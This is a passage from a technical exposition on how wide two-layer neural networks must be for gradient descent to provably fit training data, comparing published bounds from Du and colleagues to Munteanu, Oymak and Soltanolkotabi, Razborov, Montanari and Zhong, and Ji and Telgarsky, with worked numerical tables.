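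Their other condition limits the inner products between different inputs to at most ρ/√n. The n terms in the gradient of one weight vector then cannot all point the same way, so the weights move less. With both conditions the width is of order

n² K (K + ρ²) / λ₀⁴,

which is quadratic in n if K and ρ are constants. In general they are not. If all the inputs point in nearly the same direction, a unit is active either on almost all of them or on almost none, so K is about n/2 and both bounds return to n⁴. Munteanu and colleagues make the same point in a footnote.

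The conditions hold for random inputs in high dimension. In Du and colleagues' data, K is about 3. The largest inner product among the half a million pairs of inputs is about 0.15, so ρ is about 4.7. With the unstated constant set to one, the quadratic bound gives about 20 billion units, compared with 2.6 × 10¹⁴ from the quartic bound.

### Paired initialisation and the missing factor 1/√m

Munteanu and colleagues use paired initialisation, so their network's output starts at exactly zero. Amit Daniely used the same method in 2020 to analyse random inputs on a sphere, and Munteanu and colleagues apply it to arbitrary inputs. They also write the network as Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x), without the factor 1/√m, which sets the output scale α to √m in the notation used here.

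Their theorem covers ReLU networks trained on the squared loss by gradient descent with a step size of order λ₀/(n²m). If m is at least of order (n²/λ₀²) log³(n/δ), the squared error shrinks by a constant factor per step with probability at least 1 − δ. Training takes on the order of n²/λ₀² steps, as in Du and colleagues' theorem, so only the width requirement improves.

The gain comes from the weights moving less. Munteanu and colleagues do not divide the loss by α², as Chizat and colleagues do, but this changes only the speed of training and not the distance. As in the first section, no weight vector moves further than

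R′ = 2√n ‖r(0)‖ / (λ₀ α√m).

With paired initialisation ‖r(0)‖ equals ‖y‖, which is √n for labels of size one, so R′ = 2n/(λ₀α√m). The safe distance R does not depend on α, because whether a unit flips depends only on its weights. Combining the Frobenius norm with the count of units at risk from the previous section gives R = √(2π)λ₀/(32n), or about 0.078 λ₀/n. The condition R′ < R becomes

α√m > 25.5 n²/λ₀².

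With the usual output scale, α = 1, this requires √m to exceed 25.5 n²/λ₀², so m must exceed 652 n⁴/λ₀⁴. With α = √m, m must exceed only 25.5 n²/λ₀². The same inequality therefore gives Song and Yang's exponent of four at the first scale and Munteanu and colleagues' exponent of two at the second.

Munteanu and colleagues remark that removing the factor 1/√m gains nothing by itself. This is because α cancels from the movement bound. Without paired units, the starting output on each input is a random number of size about α/√2, so for large α the starting residual vector has length about α√(n/2). Substituting this into R′ gives √2 n/(λ₀√m).

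Paired initialisation alone also gains little. At α = 1 it saves a logarithm and a small constant but leaves the exponent at four. Zhu's machine-checked theorem, for example, uses paired initialisation and keeps the factor 1/√m, and its drift condition still requires a width of order n⁴/λ₀⁴, or 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ units on small tanh networks.

The theorem of Munteanu and colleagues therefore does not show that the network studied by Du and colleagues can be narrower. Its n²/λ₀² bound is better, but it seems to apply to a lazier network. Scaling up the output amounts to scaling down the labels, as Liu and colleagues objected, so the theorem could equally be stated for the usual 1/√m network with labels √m times smaller. At a width of five billion units, those labels would be about 70,000 times smaller than the ones in Song and Yang's theorem.

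### The concentration condition becomes the larger one

When the starting output is exactly zero, the starting residuals are no longer random, and the drift condition depends on δ only through the mild requirement on the number of units at risk. Munteanu and colleagues still keep the factor log³(n/δ) from Song and Yang's bound on the residuals, although their own proof shows that ‖r(0)‖² is of order n.

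δ still matters for the concentration condition. With only m/2 independent units, the entrywise argument of the previous section needs

m ≥ 16 n² log(2n²/δ) / λ₀².

For n = 1,000, λ₀ = 1/4 and δ = 0.01, this is about 4.9 billion units, while the drift condition at α = √m requires about 410 million. The drift condition is now the smaller of the two, whereas in Du and colleagues' theorem it was larger by many orders of magnitude. Lowering δ from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent now raises the width by only about a quarter.

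As a side effect, the network stays closer to its linearisation than fitting requires. At α = √m the drift bound falls as 1/m, so at 4.9 billion units it is about a twelfth of the kernel drift the proof allows. By the earlier estimate, the training outputs of the network and its linearisation differ by no more than about 1 per cent of the length of the starting residual vector.

Munteanu and colleagues write that their analysis already needs a quadratic width to keep the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel matrix large. This is a limitation of bounding the entries one by one. Each unit's contribution to H(0) is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a spectral norm of at most n. For averages of such matrices, the matrix Chernoff bound puts the probability that the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) falls below λ₀/2 at no more than n exp(−mλ₀/(16n)), even with paired units. A width of

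m ≥ 16 (n/λ₀) log(n/δ)

is therefore enough, which is about 740,000 units in the same example. Related results exist for deep networks: *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (2024) cites a theorem by which the kernel of a deep ReLU network is well conditioned if one layer has a width of order n, up to logarithms, when the data come from a suitable distribution.

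The proof also allows α to be larger than √m. If α is about 0.8 √m n²/(δλ₀), then with probability at least 1 − δ no weight vector moves far enough to flip any unit on any training input. The kernel matrix then stays exactly constant, the network matches its linearisation on the training data, and a width of order (n/λ₀) log(n/δ) is enough to fit any labels. So the worst-case exponent of n, at fixed λ₀, is four when α = 1, two when α = √m and one when α is large enough.

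Such a network would be of little practical interest. With 740,000 units, α would have to be about 3 × 10¹¹, and each weight vector would move by less than 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to change weights of order one stored in single precision.

Song and Yang ask whether a width of order n, up to logarithms and factors such as λ₀, is enough for ReLU networks. They credit the question to Yin Tat Lee, who conjectured that it is. By the calculation above, Lee's conjecture holds if the output scale may grow without limit. The interesting case is an output scale fixed at α = 1, where the gap between n and n⁴ remains.

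### A lower bound of order n

Munteanu and colleagues also show that some data sets need a width proportional to n, no matter how the network is trained. They space n points evenly around a circle in two dimensions, with n divisible by four, and give them alternating labels +1 and −1.

The hidden units have no constant term, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. We can therefore scale any nonzero input onto the square |x₁| + |x₂| = 1 without changing the sign of the output. The output is piecewise linear along the square, and its slope can change only at the four corners and where a unit switches on or off. Each of the m units switches along a line through the origin, which crosses the square twice, so the slope changes at most 2m + 4 times.

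Between any point and the point two places further on, the labels require the output to change sign and change back. A straight line cannot do this, so the slope must change at least once in between. The circle contains n/2 such stretches that do not overlap, so 2m + 4 must be at least n/2, and m at least n/4 − 2. With fewer units, the network gets the sign of at least one label wrong. This holds for every loss function and training method, because the argument uses only the form of the network's output.

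Munteanu and colleagues also describe the order-n bound as a trivial consequence of having to memorise n points. Memorisation alone doesn't seem to imply that bound, because counting weights, as in the previous section, suggests a minimum nearer n/d. The circle gives order n because its data lie in a plane, so the extra dimensions don't help.

The lower bound rules out any theorem that guarantees a fit to every data set of n points with a width that grows more slowly than n and does not depend on the data. It does not apply to well-spread inputs, and because it concerns only fitting, it does not establish how wide a network must be to stay near its linearisation.

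The example also does not show that the factors of 1/λ₀ in the upper bounds are necessary. Its neighbouring points are an angle 2π/n apart, which keeps λ₀ below about 1/n. For n ≥ 8, λ₀ is exactly zero because opposite points on the circle lie on the same line, so the upper bounds do not apply. Moving the points slightly makes λ₀ positive without affecting the counting argument. A bound of n²/λ₀² is then at least about n⁴, while the proven minimum width is about n/4. Even a hypothetical bound of order 1/λ₀, with no separate factor of n, would be consistent with the example.

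### The bounds in numbers

The table uses λ₀ = 1/4 and δ = 0.01. The columns for n = 1,000 and n = 50,000 set every constant to one and omit logarithms. The last column includes the constants and logarithms, for gradient flow and labels of size one. In the row for Song and Yang, it also assumes paired initialisation.

| Result | Width | Output scale α | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 1,000, constants included |
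|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | 1 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10³⁶ | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |
| Song and Yang | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 1 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | n²/λ₀² | √m | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 4.0 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
| Kernel well conditioned at the start, no drift | n/λ₀ | about √m n²/(δλ₀) | 4,000 | 200,000 | 740,000 |
| Lower bound (points on a circle) | n/4 | any | 250 | 12,500 | 248 |

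With inputs of dimension 1,000 and four bytes per weight, a network of 4.9 billion units takes up about 20 terabytes. A large computing cluster could hold that, so the bound of Munteanu and colleagues is the first in this line of work that one could conceivably meet for a data set of 1,000 examples. For 50,000 examples, roughly the size of a standard image benchmark, the same bound, constants included, requires about 1.7 × 10¹³ units, which would take up about 70 petabytes.

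Real data often contain near-duplicates, which can make λ₀ smaller than 1/4. Lowering λ₀ from 1/4 to 0.01 multiplies the width bounds of Du and colleagues and of Song and Yang by about 390,000, the bound of Munteanu and colleagues by 625, and the n/λ₀ width by 25.

λ₀ can also shrink as n grows, so the exponents in the table understate how the widths depend on the sample size. Zou and Gu prove that if no two inputs are closer than a distance φ, and all inputs share the same positive last coordinate, then λ₀ is at least a constant times φ/n². Substituting this lower limit turns n⁶/λ₀⁴ into n¹⁴/φ⁴, n⁴/λ₀⁴ into n¹²/φ⁴ and n²/λ₀² into n⁶/φ². Their own bound for two-layer networks, which they prove directly from the separation φ, is n⁸/φ⁴. By this measure it beats Song and Yang's, although it looks worse if one compares only the powers of n.

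### Smaller widths, and what they assume

Several papers report widths of order n or less, but under other conditions. *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* attributes a width of order n for analytic activations, such as the sigmoid and tanh, to Kenji Kawaguchi and Jiaoyang Huang. Munteanu and colleagues read that result as showing only that a network of nearly linear width can be trained on some data set, which is weaker than convergence on every data set. A 2021 paper by Jiawei Zhang and colleagues uses a form of paired initialisation with fewer than n units, but Munteanu and colleagues point out that its convergence analysis is local and does not lead to a global optimum.

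More recent work gets small widths by making assumptions about the inputs. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves that gradient flow can fit n examples with as few as order log n units when the inputs are weakly correlated. For random inputs in d dimensions, that condition typically limits the number of examples to about √d, or roughly 30 when d is 1,000. The lower bound of order n is consistent with this result because it uses points crowded around a circle, which are strongly correlated.

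Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, reach a quadratic width by a different method. They add random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow, and use the noise to control the kernel without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. Their theorem covers deep networks with smooth, bounded activations such as tanh, and requires a width of order βn/λ₁, up to logarithms. Here β is the inverse of the noise temperature and λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix of inner products between first-layer outputs. Since β must be at least of order n/λ₁, the width is at least of order n²/λ₁². The training loss then falls to a floor above zero, and reducing the noise lowers this floor but requires more width. The theorem does not cover ReLU, and the networks it describes need not be lazy, so it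 does not replace the bound of Munteanu and colleagues.

For ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on the squared loss, with arbitrary data and λ₀ held fixed, the best published exponent of n appears to be two at α = √m and four at α = 1. A brief search for work up to December 2026 found no theorem that lowers either exponent and no matching lower bound. The search did not cover proofs found by AI systems, so a better bound may exist.

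## Bounds that count parameters instead of hidden units, for well-spread data

The worst-case bounds ignore the input dimension d, although each of the m hidden units has d trainable weights. Fitting n labels means solving n equations, so a simple count suggests that md ≥ n weights could be enough. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, got closer to this count by assuming the inputs are well spread.

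Their main results cover inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, with n between d and a constant times d², and gradient descent that trains only the hidden weights. With the softplus activation, log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU, if md is at least a constant times n², then with high probability gradient descent fits any labels and the weights taken together stay within order √n of their starting values. The same holds for ReLU if md is at least a constant times n⁴/d². The starting weights have a total length of about √(md), so under either condition they move by at most a fraction of order 1/√n of that length.

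Training is also faster than in the theorem of Du and colleagues. Reducing the error to a fraction ε of its starting value takes on the order of (n/d) log(1/ε) steps, whereas in their theorem it takes on the order of n²/λ₀² steps to reduce the error by each constant factor. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix limits the step size, and for well-spread inputs this eigenvalue is of order n/d, compared with n in the worst case.

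### How far the weights travel and how fast the gradients change

The Jacobian J is the n by md matrix whose rows are the gradients of the network's output at the training inputs. These gradients include the output scale α, so JJᵀ = α²H(t). In a wide network, the smallest singular value s of J at initialisation is therefore about α√λ₀.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi get a better result than Du and colleagues by bounding how far all the weights move jointly, instead of how far each weight vector moves. Under gradient flow the weights move at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, and ‖r‖² falls at the rate 2‖Jᵀr‖². As long as no singular value of J drops below s/2, ‖Jᵀr‖ is at least (s/2)‖r‖, so each unit of distance lowers ‖r‖ by at least s/2. The path is therefore at most 2‖r(0)‖/s long.

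Let L be the most that J can change, in spectral norm, per unit of distance. Along the whole path J changes by at most 2L‖r(0)‖/s. If this is no more than s/2, the singular values never drop below s/2 and the argument closes. The condition is

4L‖r(0)‖ ≤ s².

For gradient descent with finite steps, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi need 16 in place of 4.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive a slightly weaker requirement by replacing ‖r(0)‖/s with the distance the linearised model's weights move to fit the data. If 4L times that distance is at most s, there are weights that fit the data exactly and lie within twice that distance of the initial weights. Their argument uses a fixed-point theorem, so it shows such weights exist but not that gradient descent finds them.

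The refinement matters only for some labels. When n is much larger than d, most eigenvalues of H∞ are close to λ₀, so the linearised model must travel nearly the full distance ‖r(0)‖/s to fit random labels. With 50,000 random inputs in 3,072 dimensions, ReLU and paired initialisation, it travels about a quarter of that distance to fit labels that are a linear function of the input, so by this condition they would need about a seventeenth of the width.

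For a smooth activation whose second derivative is at most one, L is α‖X‖/√m, where ‖X‖ is the spectral norm of the matrix X with the inputs as its rows. The factor ‖X‖ arises because J changes only through the weighted sums wⱼ · xᵢ. Moving the weights by a total distance D changes these mn sums by at most ‖X‖D, taken together as one vector. Up to constants, the condition becomes

m ≥ ‖X‖² ‖r(0)‖² / (α²λ₀²).

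With ‖r(0)‖ of order α√n, this bound becomes m ≥ n‖X‖²/λ₀². If all the inputs point the same way, ‖X‖² is n and the required width is n²/λ₀². So at the usual output scale, the worst-case exponent for smooth activations is two, compared with four for ReLU. If the inputs are spread evenly over all d directions, ‖X‖² is about n/d, and the required width falls to n²/(dλ₀²).

For ReLU, J changes only when units flip. If at most q units flip on any one input, J changes by at most α‖X‖√(q/m), so q may be as large as a small constant times mλ₀/‖X‖². Flipping that many units requires a lot of movement. Among m Gaussian weighted sums, only about q are smaller in size than q/m. To flip 2q units, training must therefore change at least q of the sums by order q/m, which takes a total distance of order q^(3/2)/m. Requiring this to exceed the distance travelled, √(n/λ₀), gives

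m ≥ C n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴,

where C is a constant. With ‖X‖² about n/d, this is n⁴/d³ units, or md of order n⁴/d². ReLU needs more width because its Jacobian can change in proportion to the cube root of D/√m, while a smooth activation's Jacobian changes in proportion to D/√m itself. For small movements the cube root is much larger.

### The data quantity κ(X)

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state the smooth theorem for any inputs of length one, as

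√(md) ≥ c κ(X) n, with κ(X) = √(d/n) ‖X‖ / σ²_min(X∗X),

where c depends on the activation. The numerator compares ‖X‖ with √(n/d), the smallest value it can have when n ≥ d. In the denominator, X∗X is the matrix whose i-th row lists all products of two coordinates of xᵢ, and σ²_min(X∗X) is the smallest eigenvalue of the n by n matrix with entries (xᵢ · xₖ)².

The bounds use the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of squared inner products in place of λ₀, which is harder to compute. For ReLU, the kernel entry for two inputs with inner product s expands as s/4 + s²/(2π) plus higher powers of s. Each term gives a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so λ₀ is at least 1/(2π) times that eigenvalue. For other activations a different constant replaces 1/(2π), and for softplus it is about 0.043.

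The matrix of squares has rank at most d(d+1)/2, so the bound is useless when n is larger than that. This is why the result for random inputs only covers n up to a constant times d². Oymak and Soltanolkotabi point out that higher powers can replace the squares.

For random inputs, κ(X) is a constant. At n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, ‖X‖ is about 5 and the smallest eigenvalue of the squares is about 0.8 by standard random-matrix estimates, so κ(X) is about 1.55. κ(X) grows quickly if the inputs share a common direction, because ‖X‖² is at least n times the average inner product over all pairs of inputs. If that average were 0.1, ‖X‖² would be at least 5,000 instead of about 25. At the same λ₀, the smooth condition would then require about 200 times as many units, and the ReLU condition nearly eight million times as many.

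### The labels and the failure probability

The theorems hold for labels of any size because Oymak and Soltanolkotabi scale the output weights with ‖y‖. They set half of them to ‖y‖/√(mn) and half to −‖y‖/√(mn), so in the notation used here α = ‖y‖/√n, the typical size of a label. The hidden weights in the two halves are not copies of each other, so the starting output is not zero, but it is also proportional to ‖y‖. For an activation with slope at most one, the starting residual then has length at most (2 + t)‖y‖, where t is a small allowance for an unlucky random initialisation. The width condition depends on ‖r(0)‖/α, which is therefore at most (2 + t)√n for any labels.

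This does not make large targets easier to fit, because it is equivalent to rescaling the labels to a typical size of one before training.

The failure probability in the smooth theorem is at most 1/n + exp(−t²n/(2‖X‖²)), and the required width grows as (1 + t)². In the example with 50,000 inputs, t = 0.1 makes the exponential about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and raises the required width by about 20 per cent. The width therefore depends much less strongly on the failure probability δ than in Du and colleagues' bound, which grows as 1/δ³. The term 1/n does not shrink with t, but it is a loose bound on the chance that J has a small singular value at the start. The proof bounds that chance by n exp(−mλ₀/(10‖X‖²)), which is negligible at the widths the theorem requires. For random inputs, the total failure probability also includes the chance of drawing a poorly spread data set.

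### Widths for 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions

The image benchmark CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, each with d = 3,072 numbers. For random inputs with the same n and d, and with constants and λ₀ set to one, the condition for smooth activations requires n²/d, or about 8 × 10⁵ units, and the condition for ReLU requires n⁴/d³, or about 2 × 10⁸. If md only had to equal n, 16 or 17 units would be enough.

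*Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks* (Razborov, 2022) lowered the ReLU requirement again. For random inputs, a width of order n⁴/d⁴ or n, whichever is larger, is enough up to logarithms. The proof rules out two ways a ReLU network could leave the lazy regime. Units could flip many times in total, which the n⁴/d⁴ condition prevents, or the flips could be concentrated on a small set of inputs, which the condition m ≥ n prevents. The proof relies on every subset of random inputs being well spread, not only the whole set. Razborov also works out what the earlier theorems imply for random inputs, and Song and Yang's entry in this table comes from that calculation.

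| Result | Activation | Width for random inputs | n = 50,000, d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Song and Yang | ReLU | n⁴/d² | 6.6 × 10¹¹ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | n⁴/d³ | 2.2 × 10⁸ |
| Razborov | ReLU | larger of n⁴/d⁴ and n | 7.0 × 10⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | n²/d | 8.1 × 10⁵ |
| As many weights as examples | any | n/d | 16 |

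The constants in these bounds are large. Working through the proofs of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi gives widths of about 4,100 n‖X‖²/λ₀² for smooth activations and 9 × 10⁹ n‖X‖⁶/λ₀⁴ for ReLU, before any allowance for t. With λ₀ about 0.043 for softplus and 1/4 for ReLU, the example requires roughly 3 × 10¹² softplus units or 2 × 10²¹ ReLU units. For the data in Du and colleagues' experiment, with n = d = 1,000, the ReLU bound is about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. Song and Yang's method gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ without assuming spread data, so the better exponent makes almost no difference at this size.

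Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also give a baseline that freezes the hidden weights at their random values and trains only the output weights. This is an ordinary least squares problem, and a width of order n log² n is enough for an exact fit when the data are well spread. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 50,000 units in the example, well below the 8 × 10⁵ that the smooth theorem requires to guarantee that training the hidden weights works. The baseline also trains far fewer weights, only one per unit.

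Two other papers get nearer to a plain parameter count by changing the algorithm or the analysis. Eftekhari, Song and Cevher (2019), in *Nearly Minimal Over-Parametrization of Shallow Neural Networks*, prove that a number of weights linear in n is enough with a weighted form of gradient descent. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, train all layers from a standard initialisation and obtain a width that grows more slowly than n². They say their networks may lie outside the lazy regime, so their bound concerns fitting the data, not closeness to the linearisation.

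### The smallest widths that fit random labels

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi measured how many units a network needs in practice. They drew n = 100 or n = 200 inputs from the unit sphere, gave them random Gaussian labels, and varied both the width m and the dimension d up to 25. For each pair (m, d), they trained ten softplus networks and ten ReLU networks for at most 15,000 steps. They counted a run as a success if the error fell below 0.25 per cent of the length of the label vector.

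The boundary between failure and success followed the curve md = n closely, and more closely for n = 200 than for n = 100. For n = 200 and d = 25, the curve gives m = 8 hidden units. With constants set to one, the smooth condition gives 1,600 units and the ReLU condition about 100,000. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi suggest that md slightly above n may be enough to fit random data, but warn that worst-case data could behave differently.

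Razborov reached a similar conclusion from experiments on synthetic data and sees room for theorems to improve almost all the way to md = n. Both sets of experiments test whether training fits the labels, not whether the network follows its linearisation. A network of 8 units that fits 200 random labels almost certainly does not follow its linearisation. Its initial weight vector has length about √200, or 14, and fitting labels of typical size one with the linearised model would require moving the weights at least that far, because the network has no more weights than labels and its kernel is nearly singular.

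### The starting kernel needs far fewer units

The concentration condition alone comes much closer to the parameter count. The matrix Chernoff bound of the previous section improves if one limits the spectral norm of each unit's contribution to H(0) by ‖X‖² instead of n, which is possible when the activation's slope is at most one. The smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is then at least λ₀/2, with probability at least 1 − 1/n, once

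m ≥ 20 ‖X‖² log n / λ₀.

This is a lemma in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's proof. For well-spread inputs, it requires md to be of order n log n. In the example, that means about 22,000 ReLU units, including the constant, compared with 2 × 10²¹ for the drift condition.

For random inputs, Montanari and Zhong (2020) prove in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* that once md exceeds n by a factor of some power of log(md), the starting kernel H(0) lies between (1 − η)H∞ and (1 + η)H∞. Here η is about √(n/(md)) up to logarithms. Each eigenvalue of H(0) is therefore within a factor of 1 ± η of the corresponding eigenvalue of H∞. They also show that as d, n and m grow, with n well below d², the smallest eigenvalue tends to the variance of σ′(g), where g is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU, σ′(g) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the limit is 1/4, which agrees with the estimate for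 Du and colleagues' data. When n lies well between d² and d³, the ReLU limit drops to 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09.

In a simulation with d = 20 and ReLU activations, Montanari and Zhong found that the kernel matrix stopped being singular almost exactly when md passed n. The linearised model's error on new inputs was very high near that point and fell quickly on either side of it. They also proved that once md is much larger than n, the linearised network predicts about as well on new inputs as the infinite-width kernel.

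A partial converse also holds. Consider Gaussian inputs, random ±1 labels, and a two-layer network whose weights are at most polynomially large in d. To fit substantially more than half the labels with a margin that is not extremely small, the network needs md to be at least of order n/log d. Without a limit on the weights, a handful of units with special activations can memorise any number of points, but such solutions are fragile. So for random data, counting parameters gives essentially the right width for the linearised model, and no network with weights of reasonable size can manage with far fewer parameters.

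*Neural Tangent Kernel at Initialization* (Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2023) makes weaker assumptions about the inputs, which need not come from a particular distribution. It proves that for networks with smooth activations and a fixed number of layers, a width of order n, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to make the kernel at initialization positive definite. The proof uses only the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights. That part is a sum of m rank-one matrices, so it cannot be positive definite when m < n, and the method cannot give a width bound below n. The method also does not apply when the output weights stay fixed, as they do in most of the theorems above.

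Banerjee and colleagues cite a result by Bombari and colleagues that deep networks need a width of only √n, under assumptions about the input distribution. This also fits a bound on the number of parameters, since two neighbouring layers of width √n have about n weights between them.

*MLPs at the EOC* (Terjék and González-Sánchez, 2025) shows that the kernel matrix of a deep network concentrates around its limit without the width having to grow linearly with n. This result is for the matrix divided by n, where the error is of order 1/√m. Without the division, the error is of order n/√m, and keeping it below λ₀/4 requires a width of order n²/λ₀². At small widths, the bound therefore shows that the divided matrix is close to its limit, but does not guarantee that its smallest eigenvalue is positive.

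### Why a well-conditioned start does not settle the drift

The condition 4L‖r(0)‖ ≤ s² involves both s, the smallest singular value of the Jacobian at the start of training, and L, the rate at which the Jacobian changes. The results on the starting kernel concern only s. For spread inputs and a smooth activation, s is of order α once md exceeds n log n, but the bound on how much the Jacobian changes during training is of order αn/√(md). At md = n log n, this bound is larger than s by a factor of about √(n/log n), which is about 70 for n = 50,000. It falls to the order of s only when md reaches n².

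Terjék and González-Sánchez make the same distinction. They expect their bounds on the kernel at initialisation to be enough to prove convergence when the kernel's change during training vanishes as width grows, and say that more is needed when the kernel changes substantially.

A theorem in Montanari and Zhong's paper shows what the output scale can do here. It covers smooth activations, paired initialisation, random inputs and gradient flow, and requires md to exceed n by a power of a logarithm and α to be at least a constant times n/√(md). Training then fits the data, and the trained network differs on new inputs from the fitted linearised model by at most a constant times

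(1/α) √(n²/(md)) + (1/α²) √(n⁵/(md⁴)),

measured as a root mean square. With a large enough α, a network with barely more weights than examples therefore stays close to its linearisation. In the example with 50,000 inputs, 17 units would need α to be well above 220 if constants and logarithms were one. That is a large output scale, but nothing like the 3 × 10¹¹ that the worst-case argument needed to rule out every flip.

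At α = 1, this theorem guarantees a fit once md is of order n², the same condition as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's. Guaranteeing that the network stays close to its linearisation on new inputs takes a larger m, because the second term is small only if m is much larger than n⁵/d⁴. (Montanari and Zhong write this as a condition on md, which seems to drop a factor of d.) In the example, again with constants set to one, the theorem needs about 8 × 10⁵ units to guarantee a fit and about 3.5 × 10⁹ to guarantee that the network stays close.

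Montanari and Zhong think that the gap between n and these larger values of md is probably an artefact of the proof. The proof itself gives some support for this. If the weights move by order √n in total, the root-mean-square change in the weighted sums wⱼ · xᵢ is only about √(n/(md)), which is small once md is much larger than n. The proof requires md ≥ n² because it bounds the spectral norm of the resulting change in σ′ by its Frobenius norm. The two norms are equal only if the changes follow a single pattern across all units and inputs, and the proof does not show whether training produces such a pattern.

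## Classification: width set by the margin more than by the sample size

The width bounds so far are for the squared loss, which is zero only when the network matches every label exactly. In binary classification the labels are +1 and −1, and only the sign of the output matters. The usual loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−z)) with z = y f(x), averaged over the examples. It is small whenever z is large, so each output only needs to be far enough on the correct side of zero.

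Switching from squared loss to logistic loss makes the required width depend on the margin γ instead of λ₀. Under squared loss, the residual has to vanish along every eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and λ₀ sets the slowest rate of decay. Under logistic loss, training needs only one direction in weight space that raises yᵢf(xᵢ) for all examples at once. The margin γ measures how fast these values rise along the best such direction, and n appears only inside a logarithm in the resulting bounds.

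### The margin

Let v be a function that assigns to each possible starting weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most one. For a ReLU network with inputs of length one, γ is the largest number for which some v satisfies

yᵢ E[ v(w) · xᵢ 1(w · xᵢ > 0) ] ≥ γ for every example i,

where w is a standard Gaussian vector and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since a unit is active on a given input half the time, γ is at most 1/2.

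The function v gives a way to move the weights. If unit j moves by aⱼv(wⱼ)/√m, the weights travel a total distance of at most one, and in a very wide network this raises every yᵢf(xᵢ) by at least γ under the linearisation. Raising them all from 0 to 1 therefore takes a distance of 1/γ. This makes 1/γ a target norm, the size of the smallest kernel function that puts every training point at least one unit on its correct side.

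If v(w) only needs a mean squared length of at most one, the best margin is a somewhat larger number γ₁. Its square is the minimum of qᵀH∞q over vectors q whose entries have the same signs as the labels and absolute values that sum to one. λ₀ is the minimum of the same expression over all vectors of length one. So any near-cancellation between the features of the training points makes λ₀ small, but only cancellations whose signs match the labels affect γ₁. Two nearly identical images with the same label don't make the margin small. If their labels differ and they are a distance b apart, Munteanu and colleagues show that γ is at most b/2.

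Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove that γ is at least γ₁². Since γ₁² is at least λ₀/n, γ is positive whenever λ₀ is, but γ can also be positive when λ₀ is zero. For the alternating points on a circle from the earlier lower bound, λ₀ is zero once n ≥ 8, so the squared-loss theorems do not apply, but γ equals 1/(n cos(π/n)), which is close to 1/n.

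Ji and Telgarsky also work out γ for two kinds of structured data. If a linear classifier separates the inputs with margin γ₀, then γ is at least γ₀/2. In the second kind, a distribution called noisy 2-XOR, the label depends on which of the first two coordinates is non-zero, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. They prove that γ is at least 1/(60d) for this distribution. Evaluating the integral in their proof exactly gives arctan(1/√(2d − 3))/(π√(d − 1)), which is about 1/(4.4d). The distribution has 2ᵈ points, so 1/γ can be as small as order log n.

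### The bound of Ji and Telgarsky

Ji and Telgarsky train the hidden weights of the usual 1/√m network by gradient descent with a step size η of at most 1. For a target loss ε, let

S = √(2 ln(12n/δ)) + ln(4/ε).

If the width m is at least 65,536 S²/γ⁸, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average training loss over the first T = 32S²/(γ²ηε) steps is at most ε. This width is of order γ⁻⁸ log n, with a further factor that grows as log²(1/ε). With δ = ε = 0.01, going from a thousand examples to a million at the same γ raises the required width by only 22 per cent. When each step uses one fresh example, the width bound does not depend on n.

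The proof compares the weights W(t) with a fixed reference point W* = W(0) + DU. Here U is the movement that v prescribes, and the distance D is 4S/γ. The comparison relies on a property of ReLU called homogeneity. Since σ(z) = zσ′(z), the output of the network is exactly the inner product of its weights with its own gradient,

f(x; W) = ⟨∇f(x; W), W⟩.

At every step the network is therefore a linear function of its current weights with its current features, and there is no Taylor error to control. Together with the convexity of the logistic loss, this gives

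η L(t) ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − ‖W(t+1) − W*‖² + 2η L*(t),

where L(t) is the training loss and L*(t) is the loss that the weights W* would have with the features of step t. The inequality holds at any width. When it is summed over T steps, the distances cancel in pairs, and the average loss is at most D²/(ηT) plus twice the average of L*(t). The choice of T makes the first of these terms ε/2, so it remains to show that L*(t) stays below ε/4.

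Width matters only for this last step. The output of W* with the features of step t, multiplied by the label, has three parts. The starting output contributes at least −√(2 ln(12n/δ)), and the movement DU contributes at least 3Dγ/4. The third part is the change in the contribution of the starting weights W(0) when units flip. If no weight vector has moved further than R′, at most about R′m of the m units can flip on a given input, and each had a starting weighted sum smaller than R′ in absolute value, so with the factor 1/√m the change is at most about √m R′².

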